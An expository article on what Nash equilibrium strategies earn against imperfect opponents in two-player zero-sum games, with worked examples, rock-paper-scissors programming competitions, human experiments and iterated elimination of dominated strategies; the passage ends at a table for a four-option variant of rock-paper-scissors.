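# What a Nash equilibrium strategy earns against opponents who do not play one, in two-player zero-sum games

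## What an equilibrium strategy guarantees, and what it does not

In a two-player zero-sum game, such as chess, rock-paper-scissors or two-player poker, whatever one player gains, the other loses. If the game has finitely many possible lines of play, each player has at least one equilibrium strategy (also called an optimal, minimax or maximin strategy). This strategy guarantees the player at least a certain average result against any opponent, even one who knows the strategy in advance. Game theorists call that average the value of the game, or v.

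Real opponents often fall short of equilibrium play. Against them, an equilibrium player still averages at least v, but whether she averages more depends on the game. In some games an opponent's errors reduce his payoff against an equilibrium strategy, while in others he loses nothing extra however badly he plays. Telling these cases apart requires a few definitions and one short formula.

### A game with two choices each

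Karlin and Peres (2015), in *Game Theory, Alive*, solve the following small game.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 3 | 0 |
| **Bottom** | 1 | 4 |

A table of this kind is called a payoff matrix. The row player picks a row and the column player picks a column at the same time. The column player then pays the row player the number in the chosen cell, so the row player wants that number to be large and the column player wants it to be small.

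Each row or column is a pure strategy. In a longer game, a pure strategy is a complete plan that specifies a decision for every situation that could arise. Von Neumann used this idea to reduce a game of many moves to one simultaneous choice of plans (Kjeldsen 2001, *John von Neumann's Conception of the Minimax Theorem*). The matrix can also account for dice and shuffled cards, because its entries can be average payoffs. A matrix can therefore represent poker or chess, though it would be enormous.

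If the row player settles on Top and the column player finds out, he answers Right and she wins 0. If she settles on Bottom, he answers Left and she wins 1. Each answer is a best response, a strategy that does as well as possible against a given opposing strategy. The row player can therefore guarantee herself only 1 with a pure strategy. The column player can lose as much as 3 if he plays Left and 4 if he plays Right, so with a pure strategy he can only guarantee that he loses no more than 3.

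Both can do better by randomising. A mixed strategy is a choice among pure strategies with fixed probabilities. If the row player chooses Top with probability p, she averages 3p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + 2p against Left and 4(1 − p) = 4 − 4p against Right. The first average rises with p and the second falls, so her worst-case average is highest where the two are equal, at p = 1/2. She then averages 2 against either column, and therefore against any mixture of them.

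The column player can do the same calculation. If he chooses Left with probability q, he loses an average of 3q against Top and q + 4(1 − q) = 4 − 3q against Bottom. These are equal at q = 2/3, where both are 2. The row player can guarantee herself an average of 2, and the column player can stop her from averaging more, so the value of the game is 2.

### Why the guarantee holds, and where it fails

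The two calculations did not agree by luck. Von Neumann (1928), in *Zur Theorie der Gesellschaftsspiele*, proved that they agree in every finite two-player zero-sum game. Write u(x, y) for the row player's average earnings when she uses the mixed strategy x and the column player uses y. The minimax theorem is then

max over x of min over y of u(x, y) = min over y of max over x of u(x, y) = v.

The left side is the most the row player can guarantee herself, and the right side is the least the column player can hold her to.

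A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies, x\* and y\*, each of which is a best response to the other. The guarantee follows in a few lines:

- Since y\* is a best response to x\*, the column player cannot pay less by switching. So u(x\*, y) ≥ u(x\*, y\*) for every y.
- Since x\* is a best response to y\*, the row player cannot earn more by switching. So u(x, y\*) ≤ u(x\*, y\*) for every x.

The first line shows that x\* guarantees at least u(x\*, y\*). The second shows that no strategy guarantees more, because none earns more than u(x\*, y\*) against y\*. So u(x\*, y\*) equals v, and x\* earns at least v against every opposing strategy.

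The argument still holds if the opponent knows the row player's probabilities, such as choosing Top half the time, as long as he cannot see the result of the particular draw. It also does not matter which equilibrium the opponent has in mind. *Student of Games* (Schmid, Moravčík and colleagues, 2021) points out that equilibrium strategies are interchangeable in two-player zero-sum games, meaning that one player's strategy from one equilibrium and the other player's strategy from another also form an equilibrium. We can therefore call a strategy an equilibrium strategy without naming its partner.

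The argument depends on the payoffs being zero-sum. In its first line, "the column player cannot do better" means the same as "the column player cannot make the row player do worse". In other games these are different statements, and the guarantee no longer holds. Schmid (2021) illustrates this in *Search in Imperfect Information Games* with the game of Chicken, in which two drivers reach a crossroads and each either stops or goes. Suppose a driver who stops gets 0, a driver who goes while the other stops gets 1, and both get −100 if both go.

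In one equilibrium the first driver goes and the second stops, and in another the roles are reversed. If the first driver follows the first equilibrium and the second driver follows the second, both go and they crash. Each has played an equilibrium strategy, and each gets −100. There is also a mixed equilibrium in which each driver stops with probability 100/101 and averages 0. If one driver plays this mixed strategy and the other always goes, she averages −100/101, or about −1. The other driver loses nothing by always going, since his average against her is still 0.

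An equilibrium strategy can also lose its guarantee when a zero-sum game has more than two players. If we add a third person to the crossroads game who makes no decisions, collects 200 after a crash and pays 1 when exactly one driver goes, the three payoffs always sum to zero, but the drivers are in as much danger as before. A worst-case guarantee still exists in such games (a driver who always stops is sure of 0), but playing an equilibrium strategy no longer ensures it.

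### Exploitability and approximate equilibria

Conversely, any strategy that is not an equilibrium strategy averages less than v against some opposing strategy. Kjeldsen lists this among the consequences that von Neumann drew in 1928. A strategy's exploitability is the difference between v and its lowest average payoff against any opposing strategy, which is zero for an equilibrium strategy. In the two-by-two game, always choosing Top can earn as little as 0, so its exploitability is 2. Choosing Top 60% of the time averages 2.2 against Left and 1.6 against Right, so its exploitability is 2 − 1.6 = 0.4.

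This measure matters because exact equilibria are often too hard to compute. Jeary and Turrini (2023), in *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies*, note that the available methods do not scale to a game as large as no-limit Texas hold'em. Successful poker programs work from an abstraction, a smaller game that stands in for the real one, and end up with an approximate equilibrium. The approximation keeps much of the guarantee, because a strategy with exploitability ε by definition earns at least v − ε against any opponent.

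Schmid and colleagues define an approximate equilibrium, or ε-Nash equilibrium, as a pair of strategies from which neither player could gain more than ε by switching. The two possible gains have the same total as the two strategies' exploitabilities, so one of the strategies may have an exploitability as high as 2ε.

An approximate equilibrium strategy can also earn more than an exact one. The 60% mixture earns 0.2 more than the value when the column player chooses Left and 0.4 less when he chooses Right, so on average it beats the value against anyone who chooses Left more than two-thirds of the time. Exploitability measures only the worst case. In Schmid's example, a strong chess program that loses to one clever line of play has the same exploitability as a program that always resigns.

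### Three readings of "at least as much"

Whether an equilibrium strategy does "at least as well" against a weak opponent, as people often say, depends on what its result is being compared with.

An equilibrium strategy earns v on average against an equilibrium opponent and at least v against anyone else. But v itself may be a loss. The column player in the two-by-two game loses 2 a round on average even with his best strategy. Poker players address this by alternating seats. One seat is worth v and the other −v, so an equilibrium player who alternates between them averages at least zero. Only in this sense is it correct to say, as people often do, that equilibrium play "cannot lose". Schmid adds that a win over a weaker player is possible but not guaranteed, because the equilibrium strategy may not take advantage of his mistakes.

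An equilibrium strategy can earn less than another strategy would against the same opponent. Against a column player who always chooses Left, the row player's equilibrium strategy earns 2 and Top earns 3. She also has a better option whenever he chooses Left with a probability q other than 2/3. Top averages 3q, which is more than 2 when q is above 2/3, and Bottom averages 4 − 3q, which is more than 2 when q is below 2/3. Her equilibrium strategy averages 2 whatever q is.

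Several works treat this as a defect. *Safe Opponent-Exploitation Subgame Refinement* (2022) describes equilibrium play as overly conservative against opponents of limited rationality, and Kjeldsen records a similar criticism of the minimax solution, that it is too defensive. The 2022 paper is equally clear that a best response to an estimate of the opponent's play can do badly if the estimate is wrong. A row player who switches to Top because she expects Left will earn 0 each time the column player chooses Right. Whether she should take that risk depends on how much she knows about him.

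A player using an equilibrium strategy can still lose over a given run of play, because the guarantee concerns averages. Suppose the row player pays an entry fee of 2 a round, so that the game is worth exactly zero to her. Against a column player who always chooses Left, her equilibrium strategy now wins 1 or loses 1 each round with equal probability. After 100 rounds, the probability that she is exactly level is about 8%, so by symmetry the probability that she is behind is about 46%.

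Repeated play does not lower the guaranteed average. If the equilibrium player makes a fresh random draw each round, an opponent who studies the earlier rounds learns nothing useful about the next one. The player's average result per round also varies less as the rounds add up, with a standard deviation of 0.1 after 100 rounds and 0.01 after 10,000. Poker results vary widely, and Schmid reports that competitions between poker programs often needed millions of data points to tell the entrants apart. He helped develop AIVAT, a statistical technique that reduces this noise without biasing the result.

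### Where anything above the value comes from

Fix one equilibrium strategy of the row player. Against each of the column player's pure strategies j it earns some average amount, and by the guarantee that amount is at least v. The excess over v is the surplus of the equilibrium strategy against j, written sⱼ. It is zero or positive, never negative. If the column player uses his pure strategies with probabilities y₁, y₂, …, yₙ, the row player's average is

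y₁(v + s₁) + y₂(v + s₂) + … + yₙ(v + sₙ) = v + y₁s₁ + y₂s₂ + … + yₙsₙ,

because the probabilities add up to one. Her earnings are the value plus, for each thing the opponent might do, the probability that he does it times its surplus.

In the two-by-two game both surpluses are zero, which is why the equilibrium strategy earned 2 against everybody. In a guessing game from Raghavan's *Zero-Sum Two-Person Games*, what the equilibrium strategy earns depends on the opponent. One player picks a card numbered 1, 2 or 3. The other tries to guess it, hears "High" or "Low" after each wrong guess, and pays the picker one unit per guess. The value is 9/5. The picker's equilibrium strategy is to choose card 1 with probability 2/5, card 2 with probability 1/5 and card 3 with probability 2/5. The table shows what the guesser pays on average against this strategy under each of his plans.

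| Order of guesses | Card is 1 | Card is 2 | Card is 3 | Average against the equilibrium picker | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, then 2, then 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1/5 |
| 1, then 3, then 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 9/5 | 0 |
| 2, then 1 or 3 as the answer directs | 2 | 1 | 2 | 9/5 | 0 |
| 3, then 1, then 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 9/5 | 0 |
| 3, then 2, then 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1/5 |

The first average is 2/5 × 1 + 1/5 × 2 + 2/5 × 3 = 2. A guesser who counts up from 1 half the time and starts with 2 the other half averages 9/5 + 1/2 × 1/5 = 19/10.

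A guesser who always starts with 2 is not playing an equilibrium strategy, but he still pays the equilibrium picker only 9/5 on average. A picker who noticed the habit would avoid card 2 and collect 2 every time, while the equilibrium picker earns nothing extra from it. So an opponent can be exploitable without losing anything extra to an equilibrium strategy, which gains only if he sometimes uses a plan that has a surplus.

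Even then, the picker's gain accumulates slowly. Against a guesser who always counts up, the picker expects to be 1 unit above the value after five rounds, with a standard deviation of 2 units. The expected gain takes 80 rounds to reach twice the standard deviation, at which point the gain is 16 units and the standard deviation is 8.

The formula also shows which of the opponent's pure strategies can have a surplus. When the opponent plays an equilibrium strategy, the row player earns exactly v, so every term yⱼsⱼ must be zero. Any pure strategy that he uses with positive probability in equilibrium therefore has no surplus, a fact that Karlin and Peres include in their description of equilibrium pairs. Only a mistake, meaning a pure strategy that no equilibrium strategy of its player uses, can have a surplus. In the guessing game, the guesser's equilibrium strategy is to start with 2 three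 times in five and to use each of the neighbouring plans in the table one time in five. The mistakes are counting straight up and counting straight down.

Raghavan proves a result in the other direction, the equalizer theorem. If every equilibrium strategy of the row player earns exactly v against some column, then the column player has an equilibrium strategy that uses that column. Equivalently, if a column is a mistake, meaning that no equilibrium strategy of the column player uses it, then the row player has at least one equilibrium strategy that earns more than v against it, though her other equilibrium strategies may earn only v.

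What an equilibrium strategy earns from a weak opponent therefore depends on which of the opponent's pure strategies have a positive surplus against it. One might suspect that all of these are dominated, meaning that some alternative does at least as well whatever the other player chooses.

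## Rock-paper-scissors: an equilibrium that gains from nobody

In rock-paper-scissors no pure strategy is dominated and none has a surplus, so an equilibrium player averages exactly the value of the game against every opponent. Rock beats scissors, scissors beats paper, paper beats rock, and matching choices tie. If the loser of each round pays the winner one unit, the row player's winnings are as follows.

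| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rock** | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| **Paper** | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| **Scissors** | −1 | 1 | 0 |

The two players are in the same position, so neither can guarantee more than the other, and the value is zero. The equilibrium strategy plays each option with probability 1/3. Against an opponent who always plays rock, it averages 1/3 × 0 + 1/3 × 1 + 1/3 × (−1) = 0. The other two columns contain the same three numbers in a different order, so it also averages zero against paper and scissors. A player who always chose paper would win every round against the rock player, while the equilibrium strategy on average wins a third of the rounds, ties a third and loses a third against any opponent, however skilled or predictable.

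This follows from the rule that a pure strategy has no surplus if the opponent uses it in equilibrium. In rock-paper-scissors, the opponent's equilibrium strategy is also the equal mixture, which uses all three options. Similarly, in any game where each of the opponent's pure strategies is in the support of at least one of his equilibrium strategies, he loses no more than the value on average to an equilibrium player, however he plays.

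Whether an equilibrium strategy gains from an opponent's errors depends only on the opponent's options, so one player's can gain while the other's does not. In Raghavan's guessing game, the picker's equilibrium strategy gains from some of the guesser's errors, but the guesser's doesn't reduce his losses when the picker chooses badly, because her equilibrium strategy uses all three cards.

### What a bias costs

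Suppose the row player chooses rock, paper and scissors with probabilities r, p and s. She averages p − s against rock, s − r against paper and r − p against scissors. These averages add to zero, so at least one is negative unless all three are zero, which happens only when r = p = s. The equal mixture is therefore the only equilibrium strategy, and every other mixture loses on average to at least one of the three options. A mixture's exploitability is the largest of s − p, r − s and p − r.

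A player who chooses paper 40% of the time and rock and scissors 30% each averages 0.1 units per round against rock, 0 against paper and −0.1 against scissors. Her exploitability is 0.1, so an opponent who always plays scissors expects to win 100 units from her in 1,000 rounds. In a short match, luck can easily hide a bias of this size. The opponent's expected lead reaches twice the standard deviation of the lead only after 276 rounds, when it is about 28 units.

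The best response to an opponent can differ from the move that beats her most common choice. If she plays rock 35% of the time, paper 40% and scissors 25%, scissors earns 0.05 a round against her, while paper earns 0.1. Paper does better because it beats rock, which she plays often, and loses only to scissors, which she plays least.

The opponent takes a risk to collect these gains. If he plays scissors every time to win 0.1 a round and she notices, she can switch to rock and win 1 a round from him. If he had stayed with the equal mixture, she could not have gained by switching, but he would have won nothing from her bias.

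### The RoShamBo competitions

In 1999 Darse Billings, a researcher at the University of Alberta, organised the First International RoShamBo Programming Competition (RoShamBo is another name for the game). Every program played every other in a match of 1,000 rounds. In the newsgroup thread *RoShamBo Programming Competition*, Billings (1999) told entrants that a program could see both players' earlier choices in the match but not its opponent's identity, and that it should carry no memory from one match to the next. He also said that the field would include some weak programs.

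*Playing Iterated Rock-Paper-Scissors with an Evolutionary Algorithm* (Bédard-Couture and Kharma, 2019) describes the two rankings of the programs. The open ranking added up each program's net winnings over all its matches, so it rewarded programs that beat weak opponents by large margins. The "Best of the Best" ranking counted matches won, and any result between −50 and +50 was a tie.

Billings did not accept the equal mixture as an entry. He told entrants that it was "guaranteed to finish in the middle of the pack", because it could not exploit the weaker programs. Over 1,000 rounds, its expected score against any opponent is zero, with a standard deviation of about 26 units. Its total in the open ranking therefore stays close to zero, behind every program that wins more from weak opponents than it loses to strong ones. Under the other ranking's rules, it ties about 95% of its matches.

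Random play has fared similarly in RPSContest, an online competition that Byron Knoll opened in 2011. The contest ranks programs by the share of matches they win. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, a random program wins about half its matches and tends to rank near the middle, while the leaders win 80% to 90%. Poker is different because it has plays that no equilibrium uses. Waugh (2009) notes in *Abstraction in Large Extensive Games* that the top poker programs profit from opponents' errors without trying to exploit them.

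One program, Tim Dierks's Nostradamus, beat the random player in every round by reverse-engineering its random number generator and predicting its choices. The equilibrium guarantee does not cover an opponent who knows each choice in advance. Billings announced the result as an unofficial win and kept Nostradamus out of the contest.

The official winner was Iocaine Powder, by Dan Egnor. According to an account of the results quoted in Boing Boing (2002), the organisers ran the open competition 25 times and Iocaine Powder won every time. It also finished first throughout the six sets of 25 tournaments for the Best of the Best.

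Iocaine Powder starts from several simple predictors, summarised in *Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors* (Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues, 2023). One counts how often the opponent has made each choice. Others look for an earlier stretch of play that matches the most recent rounds, and predict that the opponent will choose what he chose after that stretch. These use six different lengths of history. There is also a random guess, which keeps equilibrium play available if nothing else works.

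Iocaine Powder has six ways of turning a predictor into a candidate move, according to *Rock paper scissors algorithms*, an online guide. Suppose the predictor predicts rock. The obvious reply is paper. But an opponent who foresees paper will play scissors, so the second candidate is rock. An opponent who foresees rock will play paper, so the third is scissors. The other three candidates come from applying the same predictor to Iocaine Powder's own past choices, in case the opponent is doing that. The program tracks how well each candidate would have done so far in the match and plays the most successful one.

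Before the contest, Randolph Jones objected in Billings's thread that any program that does not play at random is predictable in principle and so will lose to some other program. He argued that the ranking would therefore depend largely on which programs happened to enter. Billings replied that a strong program would beat a large field of weaker ones, and that it would matter little exactly which programs entered. Iocaine Powder's results support Billings. Entrants in the second competition, a year later, had its source code and could test their programs against it, but Bédard-Couture and Kharma report that Iocaine Powder still came third. The winner, Andrzej Nagorko's Greenberg, extended the same design with better methods of matching past sequences.

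### The 2023 benchmark

Lanctot and colleagues turned 43 programs from the two competitions into a benchmark. 25 are entries, and the other 18 are mostly simple programs that the organisers had put into the first contest. Each pair played 1,000 matches of 1,000 rounds. The table gives some of the results, in units per match. The last column gives each program's average loss to the opponent that did best against it.

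| Program | Method | Average winnings | Worst average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenberg | Extends Iocaine Powder | 288.2 | 3.6 |
| Iocaine Powder | Several predictors, six uses of each | 255.0 | 5.0 |
| Halbot | Predicts from recent sequences | 212.4 | 176.2 |
| Pibot | Fixed sequence from the digits of pi | 4.5 | 81.0 |
| Randbot | Equal mixture | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| R226bot | 20% rock, 20% paper, 60% scissors | −212.6 | 399.8 |
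| Rockbot | Always rock | −610.1 | 1,000.0 |

Randbot, the equilibrium player, ranks 27th of the 43 programs by average winnings. Lanctot and colleagues also rank the programs by average winnings minus worst loss, and Randbot is 17th on that measure. Its worst loss, 1.2 units, is no more than noise, because it is the worst of 43 averages over 1,000 matches, each with a standard deviation of about 0.8 units.

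R226bot's result agrees closely with the exploitability formula. The best response to R226bot is to always play rock, which has an expected win of 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4 a round, or 400 a match, and at least one opponent won almost exactly that much. Against Randbot, R226bot's bias does not lower its expected score.

When a program's pattern is less obvious, the last column can be far below its true exploitability. Pibot always plays the same sequence, so an opponent who recognised it would win all 1,000 rounds, yet no program took more than 81 units a match from it. When Lanctot and colleagues trained learning algorithms against each program separately, the largest losses they found averaged 420 units, compared with 316 when the programs played each other. So although these rivals probably could not predict Greenberg, its figure of 3.6 is only weak evidence that no opponent could.

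Even Greenberg is not the best choice against every opponent. Only five of the other programs scored lower than Greenberg against every opponent in the field, and only one scored lower than Iocaine Powder against every opponent. Jones was right that no ranking of strategies holds against everybody. Billings's claim was about realistic fields, and the benchmark's learning agents provide further evidence on it. One of these agents averaged 220 units a match after training against all 43 programs. When the researchers trained it on 33 programs and tested it on the other ten, it averaged 120 to 130. Much of its success came from familiarity with the opponents, but programs written by different people still shared enough patterns of play for it to gain against programs it had not trained on.

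Other agents reached similar totals with different methods. The researchers' best agent, PopRL, trained against the field and a copy of itself, and averaged 258 units with a worst loss of 11. Chinchilla, a language model from 2022, averaged 201 with a worst loss of 46, although it had no training on the game. It predicted the opponent's next choice from a written record of the match, and the researchers had it play whatever beat that choice. An agent of a type with a provable limit on total expected loss averaged 165 with a worst loss of 16. By contrast, Regularized Nash Dynamics, which learns approximate equilibrium strategies, finished close to zero, much like Randbot.

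### People against a fixed mixture

People have biases too. *Rock Paper Scissors is not solved, in practice* (2025), an essay by a writer of rock-paper-scissors programs, reports that 35% of people open with rock. If the other two options are equally common, opening with paper earns 0.35 − 0.325 = 0.025 units on average. *Do We Detect and Exploit Mixed Strategy Play by Opponents?* (Shachat and Swarthout, 2003) studies whether people can detect and use a bias in someone else's play.

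They used a two-by-two game in which the column player pays the row player 1 if both choose Left, 2 if both choose Right, and nothing otherwise. If the column player chooses Left with probability q, the row player averages q from Left and 2(1 − q) from Right. These averages are equal at q = 2/3, where each is 2/3. By the same calculation, the row player also chooses Left with probability 2/3 in equilibrium. Both equilibrium strategies use both options, so, as in rock-paper-scissors, neither earns anything extra when the opponent departs from equilibrium.

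In the experiment, 102 students, half in each role, played 200 rounds for tokens worth 10 cents. Each student's opponent was a computer that chose Left with a fixed probability between 19% and 91%. The students knew that they would face the same decision maker throughout, but not that it was a computer or how it chose. The table shows how many tokens per round above the game's value a student could earn by always playing the best response.

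| Computer chooses Left | Row player's possible gain | Column player's possible gain |
|---|---|---|
| 19% | 0.95 | 0.48 |
| 35% | 0.63 | 0.32 |
| 51% | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| 75% | 0.08 | 0.17 |
| 83% | 0.16 | 0.33 |
| 91% | 0.24 | 0.49 |

An equilibrium player would have gained nothing in any of these cases. By contrast, a row player who always chose Right against the 19% computer would expect to earn $32.40 over the 200 rounds, compared with $13.33 at the value of the game.

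Shachat and Swarthout found that students generally exploited the computer when its frequency of Left was more than 15 percentage points from equilibrium. Their earnings in the last 100 rounds were then usually above the value by a statistically significant margin, but usually not when the computer played closer to equilibrium.

The threshold is roughly where a bias becomes easy to see. A computer that chooses Left 75% of the time is 8.3 percentage points from equilibrium, and over 100 rounds its observed frequency has a standard deviation of 4.3 points. A student who had watched 100 rounds could not be sure of the bias and had little to gain from exploiting it. A bias of 15 points is at least three standard deviations over the same number of rounds.

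Students also differed a good deal from one another. By the last 100 rounds, 35 of the 51 row players and 34 of the 51 column players had moved clearly towards the best response. All the row players had done so when the computer chose Left more than 80% or less than 50% of the time. For column players, the lower threshold was 35%. Some failed to exploit a computer that chose Left only about 30% of the time, while others earned nearly the maximum.

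The size of the possible gain does not fully explain this. Column players facing a computer that chose Left 43% of the time could gain 0.24 a round, yet not all of them moved clearly to the best response. Row players all did so against computers with a frequency just above 80%, where they could gain only about 0.13.

Shachat and Swarthout suggest that people differ in how quickly they discount past rounds. In their model, a player forms a somewhat random belief about the opponent from a weighted count of the opponent's past choices, then gives the best response to that belief. Each new round multiplies the weight of the earlier ones by a constant. Estimates of this constant range from 0.46 to 1.01 across players, where 1 means that every round counts equally. At 0.46, all past rounds together weigh less than twice as much as the latest one, so the player mostly reacts to the last choice or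 two and often misses a steady bias.

Earlier experiments had used only large biases. Shachat and Swarthout cite studies by Lieberman, from the early 1960s, and Fox, from 1972. Each study had people play against a single mixture that was more than 25 percentage points from equilibrium. In both, people adjusted their play substantially and earned more.

People respond differently when the computer plays its equilibrium mixture. Shachat, Swarthout and Wei (2011), in *Man versus Nash*, found that only a minority then played their own equilibrium strategy. In the study's zero-sum game, a larger share chose their options about equally often. If every option was in the support of an equilibrium strategy, this did not lower their expected payoff, because all such options earn the same on average against an equilibrium opponent. The equilibrium player then gains nothing from the other player's bias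 and gives that player no reason to correct it.

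## Games with dominated strategies: what repeated elimination changes

An equilibrium player gains nothing from an opponent's errors in rock-paper-scissors because the opponent's equilibrium strategy uses all three options. Many other games contain options that a player would do better to avoid. An equilibrium strategy may or may not profit when an opponent chooses one, depending on how that option compares with its alternatives.

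One strategy strictly dominates another if it earns more against every choice the opponent could make. It weakly dominates the other if it never earns less and earns more against at least one choice. *A Primer on Strategic Games* (Apt, 2011) uses these definitions, but *The Complexity of Iterated Strategy Elimination* (Pauly, 2009) calls the second relation "dominance" and uses "weak dominance" for a looser one that allows ties against every choice.

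The dominating strategy can be a mixture. In an example from Apt, Top earns the row player 2 against Left and 0 against Right, Middle earns 0 against Left and 2 against Right, and Bottom earns 0 against both. Neither Top nor Middle strictly dominates Bottom, because each ties with it in one column. But a coin toss between Top and Middle averages 1 in both columns, so it strictly dominates Bottom.

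*Complexity of (Iterated) Dominance* (Conitzer and Sandholm, 2005) gives a quick test for whether some mixture strictly dominates a given strategy. The test adds a constant to every payoff so that all of them are positive, then finds the smallest total weight on the available strategies that earns at least as much as the given strategy in every column. If the total is below 1, some mixture strictly dominates the given strategy, because putting the unused weight on any strategy raises the payoff in every column. In Apt's example, adding 1 turns the rows into (3, 1), (1, 3) and (1, 1). A weight of 1/4 on Top and 1/4 on Middle matches Bottom in both columns with a total of 1/2, so Bottom is strictly dominated.

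Apt also reports a theorem that Pearce proved in 1984. In a two-player game, a pure strategy is strictly dominated, by a pure or a mixed strategy, exactly when it is not a best response to any pure or mixed strategy the opponent might play. No belief about the opponent can therefore justify choosing a strictly dominated strategy.

### A column that becomes dominated

In the following game, as before, the column player pays the row player the number in the chosen cell.

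| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| **B** | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| **C** | 2 | 0 | −2 |

Column c is the column player's worst choice against A and against B. But against C it wins the column player 2, more than any other column, so it is undominated.

Row A strictly dominates row C, earning 1 more against a, 1 more against b and 6 more against c. The column player has a reason to choose c only if the row player might play C. If he rules out C, he loses 4 against A and 3 against B by playing c, compared with 3 and 0 by playing a, and 1 and 2 by playing b. Both a and b then strictly dominate c, so c is an iteratively dominated strategy.

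This leaves a two-by-two game. If the row player chooses A with probability p, she averages 3p against a and p + 2(1 − p) = 2 − p against b. Both equal 1.5 when p = 1/2. If the column player chooses a with probability q, he loses an average of 1 + 2q against A and 2 − 2q against B. Both equal 1.5 when q = 1/4, so the value of the game is 1.5.

Against column c, the row player's equilibrium strategy earns 1/2 × 4 + 1/2 × 3 = 3.5, which is 2 more than the value. If the column player chooses c one time in ten and otherwise plays a or b, the row player averages 1.7. The column player's equilibrium strategy also gains when the row player makes errors. Row C earns 1/4 × 2 + 3/4 × 0 = 0.5 against it, 1 less than the value.

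So an opponent can lose to an equilibrium strategy without playing anything that is dominated in the original game. A column player who chooses c may even be reasoning correctly from a strange belief. Compared with a coin toss between a and b, column c loses him 2 more against A or B and 3 less against C. If he thinks the row player will choose C, a strictly dominated row, with probability t, then c can be his best choice only if 3t is at least 2(1 − t), so t must be at least 40%.

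Each round of elimination corresponds to one more step of this reasoning. As Echenique and Friedenberg (2026) explain in *Iterated Elimination of Dominated Mixed Strategies*, a strategy survives the first round if a rational player could choose it, and survives the second if a rational player who believes the opponent is rational could choose it. Column c survives the first round but not the second.

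### Why every equilibrium strategy profits

Every equilibrium strategy earns more than v against any strategy that is strictly dominated, either in the original game or after other strictly dominated strategies have been removed. The surplus against column c is one example.

Suppose first that some strategy y′, pure or mixed, strictly dominates column j, and let x\* be any equilibrium strategy of the row player. Since y′ costs the column player less than j against every row, it also costs him less on average against x\*. Therefore

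u(x\*, j) > u(x\*, y′) ≥ v.

The second inequality is the equilibrium guarantee.

Now suppose that j becomes dominated only after some rows and columns have gone. The strategy y′ may then cost more than j against a removed row, so the argument needs x\* to avoid all the removed rows. It does, for the following reasons:

- The inequality above gives the first column to go a surplus against every equilibrium strategy of the row player. No strategy with a surplus can appear in an equilibrium strategy, so no equilibrium strategy of the column player uses that column. With the roles reversed, the same holds if a row goes first.
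- When the next strategy becomes dominated, the other player's equilibrium strategies use only what remains. The inequality therefore applies again, and no equilibrium strategy uses this one either.
- The same step repeats until nothing more is dominated.

The argument also gives a minimum for the surplus. If the column player loses at least d less with y′ than with j against every remaining row, the surplus against j is at least d. In the three-by-three game, the column player loses at least 1 less with a than with c against the remaining rows, and the actual surplus against c is 2.

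The first inequality applies to dominated mixtures too. Echenique and Friedenberg note that a mixture can be dominated even if none of the pure strategies in it is. Their example can be turned into a zero-sum game in which the row player's three options earn (4, 0), (0, 4) and (2.1, 2.1) against two columns. The value is 2.1, because the row player can guarantee that much with the third option, and the column player can prevent the row player from averaging more by tossing a coin between the columns. If the row player instead tosses a coin between the first two options, the average is 2 in each column. The third option therefore dominates this mixture, and every equilibrium strategy of the column player gains 0.1 against it.

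If strict elimination leaves each player with a single strategy, the equilibrium strategy earns more against every other pure strategy of the opponent than against the equilibrium one. Apt gives an example based on Hotelling's model of competing shops. Two vendors each choose one of 11 locations in a row, with one customer at each location. Customers go to the nearer vendor, and the vendors split those halfway between them equally. The vendors' totals always add up to 11, so subtracting 5.5 from each makes the game zero-sum.

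Location 2 attracts more customers than location 1 wherever the other vendor stands, and location 10 likewise attracts more than location 11. No other location is dominated in the first round. Location 2, for example, is not dominated because it is the best reply to location 1. Once the end locations are eliminated, location 3 strictly dominates location 2, and so on towards the middle. After five rounds only location 6 is left. The table shows how many customers a vendor at location 6 attracts.

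| Other vendor's location | Removed in round | Customers at location 6 | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 11 | 1 | 8 | 2.5 |
| 2 or 10 | 2 | 7.5 | 2 |
| 3 or 9 | 3 | 7 | 1.5 |
| 4 or 8 | 4 | 6.5 | 1 |
| 5 or 7 | 5 | 6 | 0.5 |
| 6 | Never | 5.5 | 0 |

In this game, unlike in rock-paper-scissors, an equilibrium player gains from any opponent who ever leaves the middle. Errors that take longer to eliminate also lose less here, but this is not true in general. In the three-by-three game, playing the column eliminated second lowers the column player's payoff by 2, and playing the row eliminated first lowers the row player's payoff by 1.

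### The order of strict elimination

In a finite game, the order in which strictly dominated strategies are removed does not affect which strategies remain at the end, because a strictly dominated strategy stays dominated until it is removed. The dominating strategy earns more against every strategy the opponent has, so it still does after one of the opponent's strategies is removed. If the dominating strategy is itself removed, another strategy strictly dominated it, and that strategy also dominates the original one. *Direct Proofs of Order Independence* (2010) calls relations that persist in this way hereditary.

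Suppose two people eliminate strategies in different orders, and the first stops with at least one strategy that the second removed. Of these strategies, take the one the second person removed earliest. Everything the second person removed before it is also missing from the first person's final game. The strategy must therefore be dominated there as well, so the first person stopped too soon.

Apt credits this result to Gilboa, Kalai and Zemel (1990) and, independently, to Stegeman (1990), and its extension to dominance by mixtures to Osborne and Rubinstein (1994). The result can fail in infinite games. If each player names a whole number and receives that amount, every choice is strictly dominated by a larger one, and what remains depends on how the elimination proceeds.

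Strict elimination also leaves the set of equilibria unchanged. No equilibrium strategy puts positive probability on a removed strategy, so every equilibrium of the full game is also an equilibrium of the reduced game. The converse holds too. If a player could improve on an equilibrium of the reduced game by switching to a removed strategy, some surviving strategy or mixture would earn even more against the same opponent, so the reduced game would not have been in equilibrium. The two games therefore have the same value, and a player can find every equilibrium strategy of the full game by solving the smaller one.

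### When the dominance is only weak

*Mistakes in Games* (Ganzfried, 2019) adds a fourth option, Q, to rock-paper-scissors. The table shows the row player's payoffs in this game, RPSQ, with Q listed first.

| | Q | R | P | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Q** | −1 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| **R** | 0 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| **P** | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| **S** | 0 | −1 | 1 | 0 |

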